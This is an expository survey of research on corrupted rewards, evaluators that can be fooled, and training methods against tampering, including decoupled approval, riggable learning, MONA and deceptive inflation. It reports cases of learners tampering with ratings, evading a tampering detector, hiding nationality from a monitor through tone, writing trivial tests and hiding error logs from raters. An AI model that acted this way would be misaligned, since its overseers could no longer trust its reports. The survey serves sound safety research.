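The proof uses a learner that acts at random until it has received, in every state, information about every other state. Let D be the diameter of the environment, the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart by the best route. By Markov's inequality, the best route to any given state takes at most 2D steps at least half the time. A learner that picks among |A| actions at random follows that route for 2D steps with probability 1/|A|^(2D). It therefore arrives within 2D steps with at least half that probability, and its expected time to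 arrive is at most 4D|A|^(2D).

On arrival it hears about one state drawn at random, so it needs |S| visits on average to hear about a particular one. There are |S|² pairs of places to be and states to hear about. Multiplying these together gives a bound of

4D|A|^(2D)|S|³

With 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 5, this is 20 × 4¹⁰ × 1,000, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ steps. At one step per second, the robot would need more than 600 years to learn the rewards of ten rooms.

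The bound is very loose. A learner that already knew how to reach each state could go directly there and wait for the reports it lacked, which would take fewer than 2,000 steps on average in the same environment. But the theorem guarantees only a finite time, and even this learner has to visit every state. A language model's states are all the texts it could have written so far, and no training run visits more than a tiny fraction of them. Everitt and colleagues list infinite state spaces, where the learner must generalize from one state to another, among their open problems.

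Theorem 20 extends the result from learning the rewards to acting on them. Under the conditions of Theorem 19, the learner that treats observed reward as evidence has regret per step that falls to zero in the long run, whereas under ordinary feedback it could be close to 1. The proof compares this learner with a policy that explores until it knows the true rewards, then runs UCRL2, an existing algorithm that learns the transitions with total regret growing roughly as the square root of time. Exploration adds only a fixed amount of regret, so the comparison policy's regret per step also falls to zero. The evidence-weighing learner assigns some probability to every environment it considers possible and minimizes expected regret over all of them. If its regret kept growing at a steady rate in any one of them, its expected regret would eventually exceed that of the comparison policy, which is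 impossible.

Here too, the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. In the ten-state environment, the bound in the proof is about 0.04 per step after a trillion steps, but after a billion it guarantees nothing. The theorem also doesn't cover Q-learning, which has no procedure for comparing reports.

### Human actions, stories and careful evaluation

Everitt and colleagues apply the two conditions to three proposals for teaching a learner what people want. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and the learner act in the same environment, and the learner infers the true reward from the human's actions. If she walks past the bathroom to the kitchen, the learner can infer that she expects the kitchen to be at least as good. But it sees only her actions in its current state, which mostly provide evidence about states a few steps away. The learner may therefore be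 able to check any one state from fewer than 2q places. Everitt and colleagues call CIRL a borderline case, better than ordinary reinforcement learning but open to the same kind of error.

Everitt and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from stories. A news report or a novel can describe almost any situation, and the learner can hear it in almost any room. If 10 rooms out of 1,000 have faulty channels, the learner needs to hear about each situation in only 21 of them. The fault could also affect the stories themselves. Everitt and colleagues imagine a learner that finds a state where it hears only stories praising it, but that state would be one source among many. Their view that stories solve the problem under "reasonably realistic assumptions" seems too optimistic, because they do not explain how a learner should turn a story into a number between 0 and 1.

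Occasional careful evaluation satisfies the other condition. The robot returns to a laboratory where engineers have checked the channel, and a supervisor tells it how good various situations are. One such place is enough, no matter how many others are corrupt. But the supervisor must know what those situations are like. If she judges the bathroom from video recorded by the robot's faulty camera, her judgement will be wrong even though the laboratory channel transmits it correctly.

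Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements.

### A robot that misreads the human's actions

Researchers had already disagreed informally about CIRL. Some argued that a CIRL learner is safe because it aims to learn what the human prefers and so has no incentive to corrupt the evidence. Others replied that the learner still depends on its sensor readings. Everitt and colleagues support the second group with a two-state example, in which the states could be a kitchen and a bathroom.

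The robot can go to either room regardless of what the human does, or it can wait and let her try to move it. While it waits in the bathroom, she can pull it towards the kitchen or push it back. It ends up in the kitchen with probability 1 − p after a pull and 0.5 − p after a push. The robot doesn't know p. Her actions have no effect while it is in the kitchen. The robot waits in the bathroom many times, and each time its camera records a push. It considers two explanations.

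| | She prefers the kitchen | She prefers the bathroom |
|---|---|---|
| Value of p | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bathroom camera | faulty | accurate |
| What she does | pulls | pushes |
| What the camera records | a push | a push |
| Chance that the robot moves to the kitchen | 50 percent | 50 percent |

Both explanations predict exactly what the robot observes, so waiting won't help it tell which is true. If the robot thinks the camera is more likely to be working than faulty, it concludes that she wants it in the bathroom and stays there permanently. If she actually prefers the kitchen, its regret is the maximum possible. All its evidence about her preference comes from the bathroom, the corrupt state.

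Either of two changes would help. If the robot learned elsewhere that p is 0.5, it would know that it never ends up in the kitchen after a push. Since it ends up there half the time, the recorded pushes would have to be false. Alternatively, if the human could also move the robot while it was in the kitchen, her actions there would be a second source. But with only two rooms and one possible fault, the two sources might contradict each other unless the robot knew that the kitchen was safe.

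The example needs a misread action and an unknown probability that happen to cancel out. Everitt and colleagues accept that this is much more elaborate than the shower example, and that CIRL learners may be less vulnerable for that reason. They also work out informally which states give evidence about which others, but leave a precise condition for CIRL as an open problem.

### Faulty places and shared blind spots

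Theorem 19 assumes that each state either has an accurate channel, which reports every reward correctly, or is one of at most q corrupt states. Whether a report is reliable therefore depends on where the learner receives it, not on which state it describes. This assumption suits a sensor that fails when wet, since it would be unreliable about every state's reward while in the shower but would work normally in the kitchen, even when reporting the shower's reward. Everitt and colleagues defend the assumption for faults of this kind, but suggest that an irrational human or a mistaken evaluation probably needs a different one.

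Evaluators tend to go wrong in the opposite way. Suppose 100 programmers review code, and none knows about a security flaw that occurs in one program out of a thousand. Each judges 99.9 percent of programs correctly. But if each programmer counts as a source, all 100 are corrupt by the definition above, because each gives at least one false report. The number of sources then cannot exceed 2q. The theorem rightly offers no guarantee, since all 100 would approve a program with that flaw. Hiring 900 more programmers with the same training would not change the result.

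In other cases the definition is too strict. Five programmers with five separate blind spots all count as corrupt under it, yet at least four of them are right about any given program. A majority vote needs only that most evaluators are right on each question, which depends on how much their errors overlap.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose each of five evaluators gives the wrong verdict on 20 percent of outputs, choosing between "correct" and "incorrect". If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or five of them err:

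10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

If five evaluators decide by majority vote, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time independently of the others, the panel is wrong 5.8 percent of the time. With eleven evaluators, this falls to about 1.2 percent. If the evaluators always err together, the panel is wrong 20 percent of the time, and enlarging it makes no difference.

Real panels are likely to fall in between. Suppose 10 percent of outputs fool everyone, and each evaluator errs independently on about 11 percent of the rest. Each evaluator is still wrong on about 20 percent of all outputs. A majority vote of five is wrong on about 11 percent, and nearly all of those errors are on the outputs that fool everyone. A panel of a thousand would still be wrong on 10 percent.

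*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general version. If voters share some common influence and are otherwise independent, then as their number grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that the influence makes a typical voter more likely wrong than right. Shared influences that never go that far only slow the improvement down. The paper also calculates how many independent voters a panel of n is worth, measured by how much its vote share varies:

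n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here γ is the correlation between two voters' errors. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones. Language models' errors can be much more correlated than that, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine model judges is worth about two independent ones.

These calculations treat the outputs as given, but a learner in training changes its outputs to win approval. Suppose that all the outputs are flawed, and that each of five evaluators always accepts a particular 20 percent of them, with each evaluator's blind spots independent of the others'. About 5.8 percent of the outputs would then win a majority every time, and training would favour them because no others earn approval. A larger panel with independent blind spots would leave fewer such outputs. If the evaluators' mistakes were instead random each time,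 no flawed output would win reliably, and training would have much less to exploit.

Shared errors also undermine attempts to identify and ignore bad sources. A natural test is to count how often each source disagrees with the majority. *ALIVE* (2026) proves that this rate can differ from the source's true error rate by up to the majority's own error rate. If four evaluators misjudge the same 20 percent of outputs and a fifth is always right, the fifth will disagree with the majority 20 percent of the time and the other four never will, so a learner that dropped the outlier would lose its only accurate source.

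### When every source is wrong in the same way

If every source could be wrong about everything in a consistent way, the no-free-lunch theorem applies again. For every environment, there is another with the true rewards reversed and all the reports unchanged, and the learner cannot tell the two apart. In the two-state example, only the limit of one corrupt state ruled out true rewards of 1 and 0. Without that limit, all four possibilities are consistent with the two matching reports. Even a thousand matching reports would not rule any of them out, because the sources would agree whether they were all accurate or all had the same fault.

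Much the same ambiguity appears when a reward model learns from several experts. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each expert k a trust value αₖ and assume that

P(expert k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−αₖ(R(A) − R(B)))

A positive trust value means the expert tends to choose the better option, zero means the choices carry no information, and a negative value means the expert tends to choose the worse option. The model learns the reward R and the trust values together, so it can reverse the judgements of a consistently wrong expert and learn from them. But reversing the sign of R and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data fit three honest experts and two contrary ones exactly as well as two honest experts, three contrary ones and the opposite reward.

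Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable experts outnumber contrary ones. Training begins with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in every expert, so the larger group determines which way the reward first moves, and the trust values then adjust to match. In their synthetic experiments, the method found the right direction in about 99 percent of the cases where the assumption held. On four simulated control tasks, it learned good policies where a standard method that weights all experts equally failed. But it gives each expert only one trust value, so it cannot represent a panel whose members are right about most things but all wrong about one.

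A limit on shared error therefore has to come from knowledge about the sources, such as how they work and what could mislead them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make this argument about safety methods in general. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They also compare seven alignment methods and list four that would fail if judging work were not much easier than doing it: RLHF, feedback from AI evaluators, training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, and debates between models in front of a human judge. Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. If it is right, adding AI evaluators to a panel of human raters would be a poor cross-check on work too hard for either to judge. They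 do not expect the same failure from representation engineering, which reads and adjusts a model's internal activity, although a model that had learned to deceive early in training might defeat that too.

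## Collecting feedback on actions the learner did not take

Cross-checking needs several sources with different faults, but a developer may have only one evaluator, and the learner's actions may change her ratings. Uesato, Kumar, Krakovna and colleagues designed a training method for this case in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The learner takes one action and receives a rating for another, so an action that inflates ratings gets no extra credit for it. This works if the inflation is the same for every action the evaluator rates, but it can fail if the learner has persuaded her to favour one kind of action.

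### Rating one action while taking another

The method replaces reward with approval, which is the evaluator's judgement of how well an action will turn out, including its later consequences. For example, a programmer might rate writing tests highly because she expects them to save time next month. Since the evaluator has already considered the future, the learner can be myopic, meaning that it tries to get the highest rating for its next action and ignores later ratings.

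Carrying out an action could still corrupt its rating. The simplest precaution would be for the learner to describe each action and wait for a rating before carrying it out, but then it could do nothing until the evaluator answered. Under decoupled approval, the learner independently draws two actions from its policy at each step. It carries out the first and asks the evaluator to rate the second. Training uses only that rating, which the evaluator can give later.

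### Why the corruption cancels

Let δ(s, k) be the evaluator's true approval of action k in state s. Uesato and colleagues assume that the action the learner carries out can add an amount c to the rating the learner observes, making it δ(s, k) + c. This amount can depend on what that action did, but not on the action k the learner asked about.

In policy-gradient training, the learner adjusts its policy after each rating. Write ∇log π(k | s) for the adjustment that makes k more likely. The learner multiplies it by the rating, so high ratings have a larger effect. On average, the update is

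E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

The corruption term splits into a product because the learner drew its two actions independently. The second factor is zero. Probabilities add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely, and these adjustments cancel on average when actions are drawn from the policy. This leaves the update the learner would have received from uncorrupted ratings.

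Suppose the learner can choose between an honest action worth 0.6 and a tampering action, which is worth 0 but adds 1 to any rating the evaluator gives at that step.

| Action taken | Action rated | Observed rating |
|---|---|---|
| honest | honest | 0.6 |
| honest | tampering | 0 |
| tampering | honest | 1.6 |
| tampering | tampering | 1 |

Ordinary training rates the action the learner took, so honesty receives 0.6, tampering receives 1, and training favors tampering. Under decoupled approval, a learner that tampers with probability p observes an average rating of 0.6 + p for the honest action and p for the tampering one, so honesty rates 0.6 higher whatever p is.

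Inflated ratings do not keep a learner stuck at tampering 90 percent of the time, even though nine out of ten of them go to the tampering action, because policy-gradient updates are larger for rarer actions. With these probabilities, a point of inflation moves the policy by 0.1 towards tampering when the rating is for tampering, and by 0.9 towards honesty when it is for honesty. On average, there are nine moves towards tampering for each move towards honesty, so the effects of the inflation cancel out.

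Q-learning has no such compensation built in. Uesato and colleagues tested it on a problem with two actions. The desired action was worth 1, and the tampering action was worth 0 but added 10 to ratings. When the learner's policy favored tampering, it both tampered and asked about tampering more often, so high ratings tended to coincide with questions about tampering. They corrected this by making updates larger for actions the learner seldom asked about. The corrected learner preferred the desired action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 percent of runs. Without the correction this happened in 15 percent of runs, and without decoupling it never happened.

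### Experiments with movable ratings

The main experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D environment where the learner collects apples. The simulation stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, and the learner can change the rating by pushing or carrying a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

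| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Q-learning, reward the blocks could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last learner had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is probably the rate at which learners move them by accident. Decoupled policy gradients tampered no more often than that. But much of the improvement came from the earlier switch to approval and myopic training. The approval learners did not seek out blocks, but they tampered with any they came across on the way to the apples. Decoupling then removed about half of the remaining tampering for Q-learning and two-thirds for policy gradients.

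The team also tried penalizing tampering directly. They trained a detector that caught every tampering episode by a learner it had not seen, then used it to penalize a new learner. The new learner learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered in 84 percent of episodes.

In another test on 1,000 small random environments, decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80 percent of the evaluator's true return every time, while the version without decoupling did so 35 percent of the time. A second REALab task is less informative, because its evaluator had learned to mark down tampering and none of the approval learners tampered often.

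The evaluator in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true reward. The learner could interfere with the record of the evaluator's judgement but not with the judgement itself, so the experiments do not test what happens when the learner can persuade the evaluator.

### When an evaluator comes to favour one kind of action

Persuasion seldom raises all ratings equally. Suppose the learner can submit either tested code, worth 0.6, or untested code, worth 0, with a note arguing that tests are a waste of time. The note adds 1 to the programmer's next rating if that rating is for untested code, and otherwise has no effect. A learner that writes the note with probability p observes average ratings of 0.6 for tested code and p for untested code.

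Decoupled training favours tested code only while p is below 0.6. Above that, each update makes the note more likely and widens the lead of untested code. Ordinary training would favour the note at any p, so decoupling still helps when the learner seldom tries to persuade anyone. But it helps much less if persuasion lasts. If each note affects the next ten ratings, a learner that writes one 9 percent of the time will keep the evaluator under the influence of a recent note about 60 percent of the time. The threshold therefore falls from 60 percent to about 9 percent. If the evaluator stays persuaded permanently, a single note is enough to make training favour untested code.

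Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that the method would still work if the learner chose these actions rarely enough, but they leave the proof to later work. They also note that decoupling makes the evaluator's job harder, because she has to imagine the results of actions the learner does not take.

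### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give a general account of this kind of influence in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They consider a learner that is still learning which reward function to maximize while it acts on what it has learned so far. Its learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function R, given the learner's full history h of actions and observations.

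A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment μ, which the learner can discover but not change:

P(R | h) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The history matters here only as evidence about which environment the learner is in. A process is riggable if the learner's choice of actions changes the reward function it ends up with on average.

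For example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their goal. Banking is easier, so a child who wants to be a banker receives a reward of 10, while one who wants to be a doctor receives 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either of them only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother.

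A learner that can rig the process may even choose an action that scores worse by every standard it is considering. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point. Judged as a banker, the child would get 9 points for asking her and 10 for asking the father. Judged as a doctor, the child would get 0 and 1. Asking the father is better by either standard, but the child still asks the mother, because asking her leads to being judged as a banker and getting 9, while asking the father leads to being judged as a doctor and getting 1.

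The learner may also avoid asking for feedback. In a gridworld version of the example, the learner could predict that both parents would say "doctor". It never asked them, so it remained officially undecided and went for the banker's money. It calculated its reward as 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1.

A learner can still manipulate a process that it cannot rig. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player that learns from a coin flip which side it will play, and gets a reward if that side wins. Before the flip, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Each colour still has a 50 percent chance of being the one it wants to win, so the process is not riggable. But the player will switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

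Armstrong and colleagues propose having the learner maximize the reward function it would have learned if it had followed some fixed default policy. For the programmer, this could be the standard she would have held if the learner had never argued with her. The learner then gains nothing by persuading her, but somebody has to work out what she would have thought. They also conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want to correct their mistakes later may therefore have to accept some risk that the learner will influence the process.

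### Removing the payoff from later steps

A developer who cannot make the evaluator immune to influence can still limit what the learner gains from it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Instead of maximizing its total reward, the learner picks the action that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The learner can still learn a long plan, but only if the evaluator can see why each step is useful.

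MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the learner earns a high reward for something its designers don't want by combining steps that would not be enough on their own. Under MONA, a learner that persuades a programmer to accept untested code gets no credit for her later approvals. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the learner has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to manipulate its present rating, so MONA does not protect against a single answer that wins approval by being misleading. Uesato and colleagues trained their non-decoupled approval learners in much the same way, and those learners tampered with the blocks within reach.

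Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was meeting a request to sort a list by writing the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order, and code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA learner wrote code that sorted the list. It had a lower observed reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.)

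In another setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on that summary. The correct answers matched nationality every time and cash flow 70 percent of the time, so a learner that ignored nationality could average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary learner exceeded this with almost no penalties from a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to use a more doubtful tone when describing English applicants, for whom the correct answer was always to reject. The MONA learner scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

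The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the learner is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but a learner that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Learners that planned only one step ahead did not block the camera, and those that planned further ahead blocked it more often.

The protection depends on how the evaluator decides what to approve. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model and using the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The learner soon used tone to convey nationality to the copy. The evaluator has to judge whether a plan looks good before it is carried out, because approval based on results rewards whatever produced them.

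### What MONA costs

This restriction also prevents MONA from rewarding good ideas that the evaluator does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players mistook the move for a blunder before recognising it as brilliant, so an evaluator would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the evaluator's foresight is perfect. If the evaluator's estimates instead reflect how an expert would continue from each position, MONA does at least as well as that expert but may do worse than ordinary training. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' misbehaviour.

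Another drawback is that somebody has to supply the foresight. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested what happens when that source is imperfect. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, the learner cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes under ordinary training and in none under MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9 percent of the time. But their approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers, one trained to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict cheating. The best learner never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

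That learner trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from single runs. As Heath points out, a learner that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The classifiers had also learned to recognize the cheat, while MONA is meant for cases where the evaluator cannot recognize it. The experiment therefore does not show whether a learner trained long enough to become competent would start cheating under imperfect approval.

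## Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Decoupled approval and MONA limit what a learner can gain by changing its evaluator. A learner can also win approval by showing an unchanged evaluator something misleading, as a simulated robot did in early work on learning from human comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied RLHF to short clips of a learner's behaviour. The method needed feedback on less than 1 percent of the learner's interactions with its environment. A simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which an evaluator made in less than an hour.

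OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes another robot, which was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators wanted a real grasp, but they could not judge depth well from the video, so they approved clips in which they mistakenly believed one had happened. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

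That remedy depended on someone noticing the trick and knowing what information was missing. It is harder to apply to a language model that does much of its work out of sight. For example, a ChatGPT user can rate an answer without seeing the web pages the model read before writing it.

### Rating what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this problem. The learner sees the full state of its environment, while the evaluator sees only an observation of each state, such as a line in a log. One run of a task is a sequence of states s, and its true return G(s) is the total of its true rewards. The evaluator sees the matching sequence of observations o. She forms a belief B(s′ | o), which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might lie behind those observations, and judges the run by its average return under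 that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ over s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

When the evaluator compares two runs, her choice depends on the difference between their believed returns, according to the same formula that reward models use. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF learns the believed return G_obs, up to a constant, and treats it as the true return G. The learner therefore maximizes J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the runs that policy π produces, although its designers wanted it to maximize J(π), the average of G.

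Suppose a learner installs software and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 1 and a failure −1. A success prints a confirmation and a failure prints an error, so the evaluator rates both correctly and the average rating is 0. But the learner can also discard error messages, which leaves a blank log after a failure. The evaluator is used to programs that finish quietly and takes a blank log for a success with probability 0.9. She therefore rates it

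0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

A learner that hides every failure receives an average rating of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. It still fails half the time, and its true average return is still 0.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how far the evaluator's judgement of a run is off in each direction. The overestimation error E⁺ and the underestimation error E⁻ are

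E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaging these over a policy's runs gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π). In the installation example, the evaluator overestimates each hidden failure by 1.8. Half of all runs are hidden failures, so the hiding policy has an average overestimation error of 0.9.

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it looks better to the evaluator (higher J_obs) and the evaluator overrates it more (higher average overestimation error). The hiding policy shows deceptive inflation relative to the honest one, because both quantities are 0 for the honest policy and 0.9 for the hiding policy.

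A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return J. Typically, the learner sacrifices true return to give the evaluator a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and leave the rest of the hour for planning. A student who spends the whole hour on last week's work gives the advisor a fuller account but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

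### Why training produces at least one of them

Theorem 4.5 connects these definitions to RLHF. It assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Let π* be a policy that maximizes J but not J_obs, and let π_obs be a policy that maximizes J_obs but not J. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof starts from the fact that the evaluator cannot both overestimate and underestimate the same run. At least one of the two errors is therefore zero, and E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) equals G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy's runs gives

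E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The right-hand side is the amount by which the policy looks better than it is. This amount must be larger for π_obs than for π*, because π_obs looks better and is actually worse. Writing out the equation for both policies and subtracting gives

[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive, so overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both. A rise in overestimation is deceptive inflation here because π_obs also looks better. A fall in underestimation is overjustification because π_obs is actually worse.

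The theorem does not cover the installation example as it stands. Hiding a failure carries no penalty there, so the hiding policy has the same true return as the honest one. A small penalty would change this. If a hidden failure were worth −1.1 because it takes longer to debug, the evaluator would rate a blank log at 0.79. The hiding policy would still have an average rating of about 0.9, but its true return would be −0.05.

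The theorem also gives no minimum size for either error, so we can't use it to estimate how much harm to expect. Training can also select a bad policy that the evaluator underrates. In an example from Lang and colleagues, she underrates a suboptimal action, but training still selects it because she confuses the best action with a terrible one.

### No right amount of trust

Lang and colleagues give an example where an evaluator cannot avoid these problems by adjusting how much they trust silence. A learner has installed the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success is worth 5 and failure −1, and half of all attempts succeed. With the default settings, a failure prints an error but a success prints nothing, so a success leaves the same log as stopping after Python. A "verbose" setting reports success in a long log that the evaluator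 would rather not see, so success is then worth only 4.

The table shows each option's average value, calculated from these figures, for evaluators who interpret silence as a successful installation 10 or 90 percent of the time.

| After installing Python, the learner | True value | Value as it looks at 10% trust | Value as it looks at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| installs NumPy with default settings | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
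| installs NumPy with the verbose setting | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The default installation is the best option, but neither evaluator's feedback leads to it. The distrustful evaluator's learner gives up 0.5 on average to prove that it did the work, which is overjustification. The trusting evaluator's learner does no work and gets credit for it, which is deceptive inflation. Training switches from the first behavior to the second at 30 percent trust. The default installation doesn't look best at any level of trust, because stopping produces the same silence without the risk of a visible error.

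The definitions do not exactly match their names. The learner that stops working also counts as overjustifying, because it leaves no work for the evaluator to underrate and so lowers her underestimation error without telling her anything.

Rating more cleverly may not help the evaluator either. In another example by Lang and colleagues, no way of rating can make RLHF select the best action. The example is abstract, but its structure matches the case of a learner that can repair a bug, disguise it or leave it alone. A repair occasionally fails and leaves the bug visible, while a disguise never does. The evaluator cannot tell a repaired program from a disguised one, so she has to rate them the same. If she rates programs that look repaired above those with a visible bug, RLHF selects disguising, because it makes a program look repaired more reliably than an actual repair does. If she rates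 them lower, RLHF selects leaving the bug alone.

### When known beliefs recover the true return

Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's ratings as ratings of what happened, but a system that knew her beliefs could treat them as ratings of what she thought had happened. In the NumPy example, suppose the system knows that she takes silence for success 10 percent of the time, and her choices imply a value of 0.5 for a silent log. The states in a run that stops after Python also occur in runs she sees clearly, and those runs show that stopping is worth 0. The 0.5 must therefore come entirely from the 10 percent chance of a silent success, so a silent success must be worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. With that value, the learner correctly chooses the default installation.

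Theorem 5.2 states when such a calculation is possible. Let Γ be the operation that adds up state rewards into returns, and let B be the operation that turns returns into believed returns. The evaluator's choices determine the true return function, up to a constant, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Each member of the set on the left is a change to the return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce and that averages to zero under her beliefs, whatever she observes. Such a change therefore doesn't affect her choices. Lang and colleagues call this set the ambiguity. As with the mirror environments in the CRMDP proof, more data of the same kind cannot remove it.

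In their other main example, the feedback leaves some ambiguity about what the evaluator values. The learner tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics cards, and can switch off error messages first. A successful installation prints the same confirmation either way, so the evaluator's choices can be used to infer only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she considers them equally likely and the average is 10. Both could be worth 10, but success with error messages on could also be worth 0 and success with them off 20, in which case the learner should switch them off before every attempt. Lang and colleagues also construct a case where a return function fits the feedback perfectly but leads to worse behaviour than ignoring the evaluator's beliefs.

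The researchers tested belief-aware training in four small settings with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the system knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all four, while the belief-aware version learned the optimal one in three. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

A real system would know an evaluator's beliefs only approximately. Theorem 5.4 shows that if there is no ambiguity and the error in the assumed beliefs is small enough, the error in the inferred return is at most proportional to it. But the constant can be large. If the system in the NumPy example assumed 20 percent trust when the true figure was 10 percent, it would value a silent success at 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The default installation would then seem worth 0.75, less than the 1.5 for the verbose one, and the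 learner would overjustify again.

### Beliefs about features

Few people could assign probabilities to every sequence of states a computer might have gone through, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or simple. The true return of a run is the sum of its feature strengths, each weighted by how much she values that feature. Her rating is the same sum, but with the strengths she believes are present. The system knows both sets of strengths and has to work out how much she values each feature.

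Their Theorem 2.11 shows that the system can recover the true return if the true features of every possible run are a weighted combination of the features the evaluator believes she has seen in the runs she rates. Her beliefs can therefore be mistaken, as long as they cover enough different features and the system knows what they are.

In one of their examples, the relevant features are vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because she believes that none of them has a vulnerability, her ratings would be the same whether she hated or loved vulnerabilities. A system could infer from this feedback a return function that rewards vulnerabilities.

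The ambiguity disappears if she also rates one piece of code with a vulnerability she notices. Suppose, to use invented figures, that she gives a 3 to the valid code whose vulnerability she missed and a −2 to otherwise identical code with a vulnerability she notices. A vulnerability then lowers the score by 5, so the system can lower the score of the code she misjudged from 3 to −2.

The system can make this correction only if something other than the evaluator's judgement shows that the code contained a vulnerability and that she missed it. The method is therefore most useful where it is easier to find out what the learner did than what people value. Lang and Forré state a similar assumption, that the belief model is easier to know than the return function.

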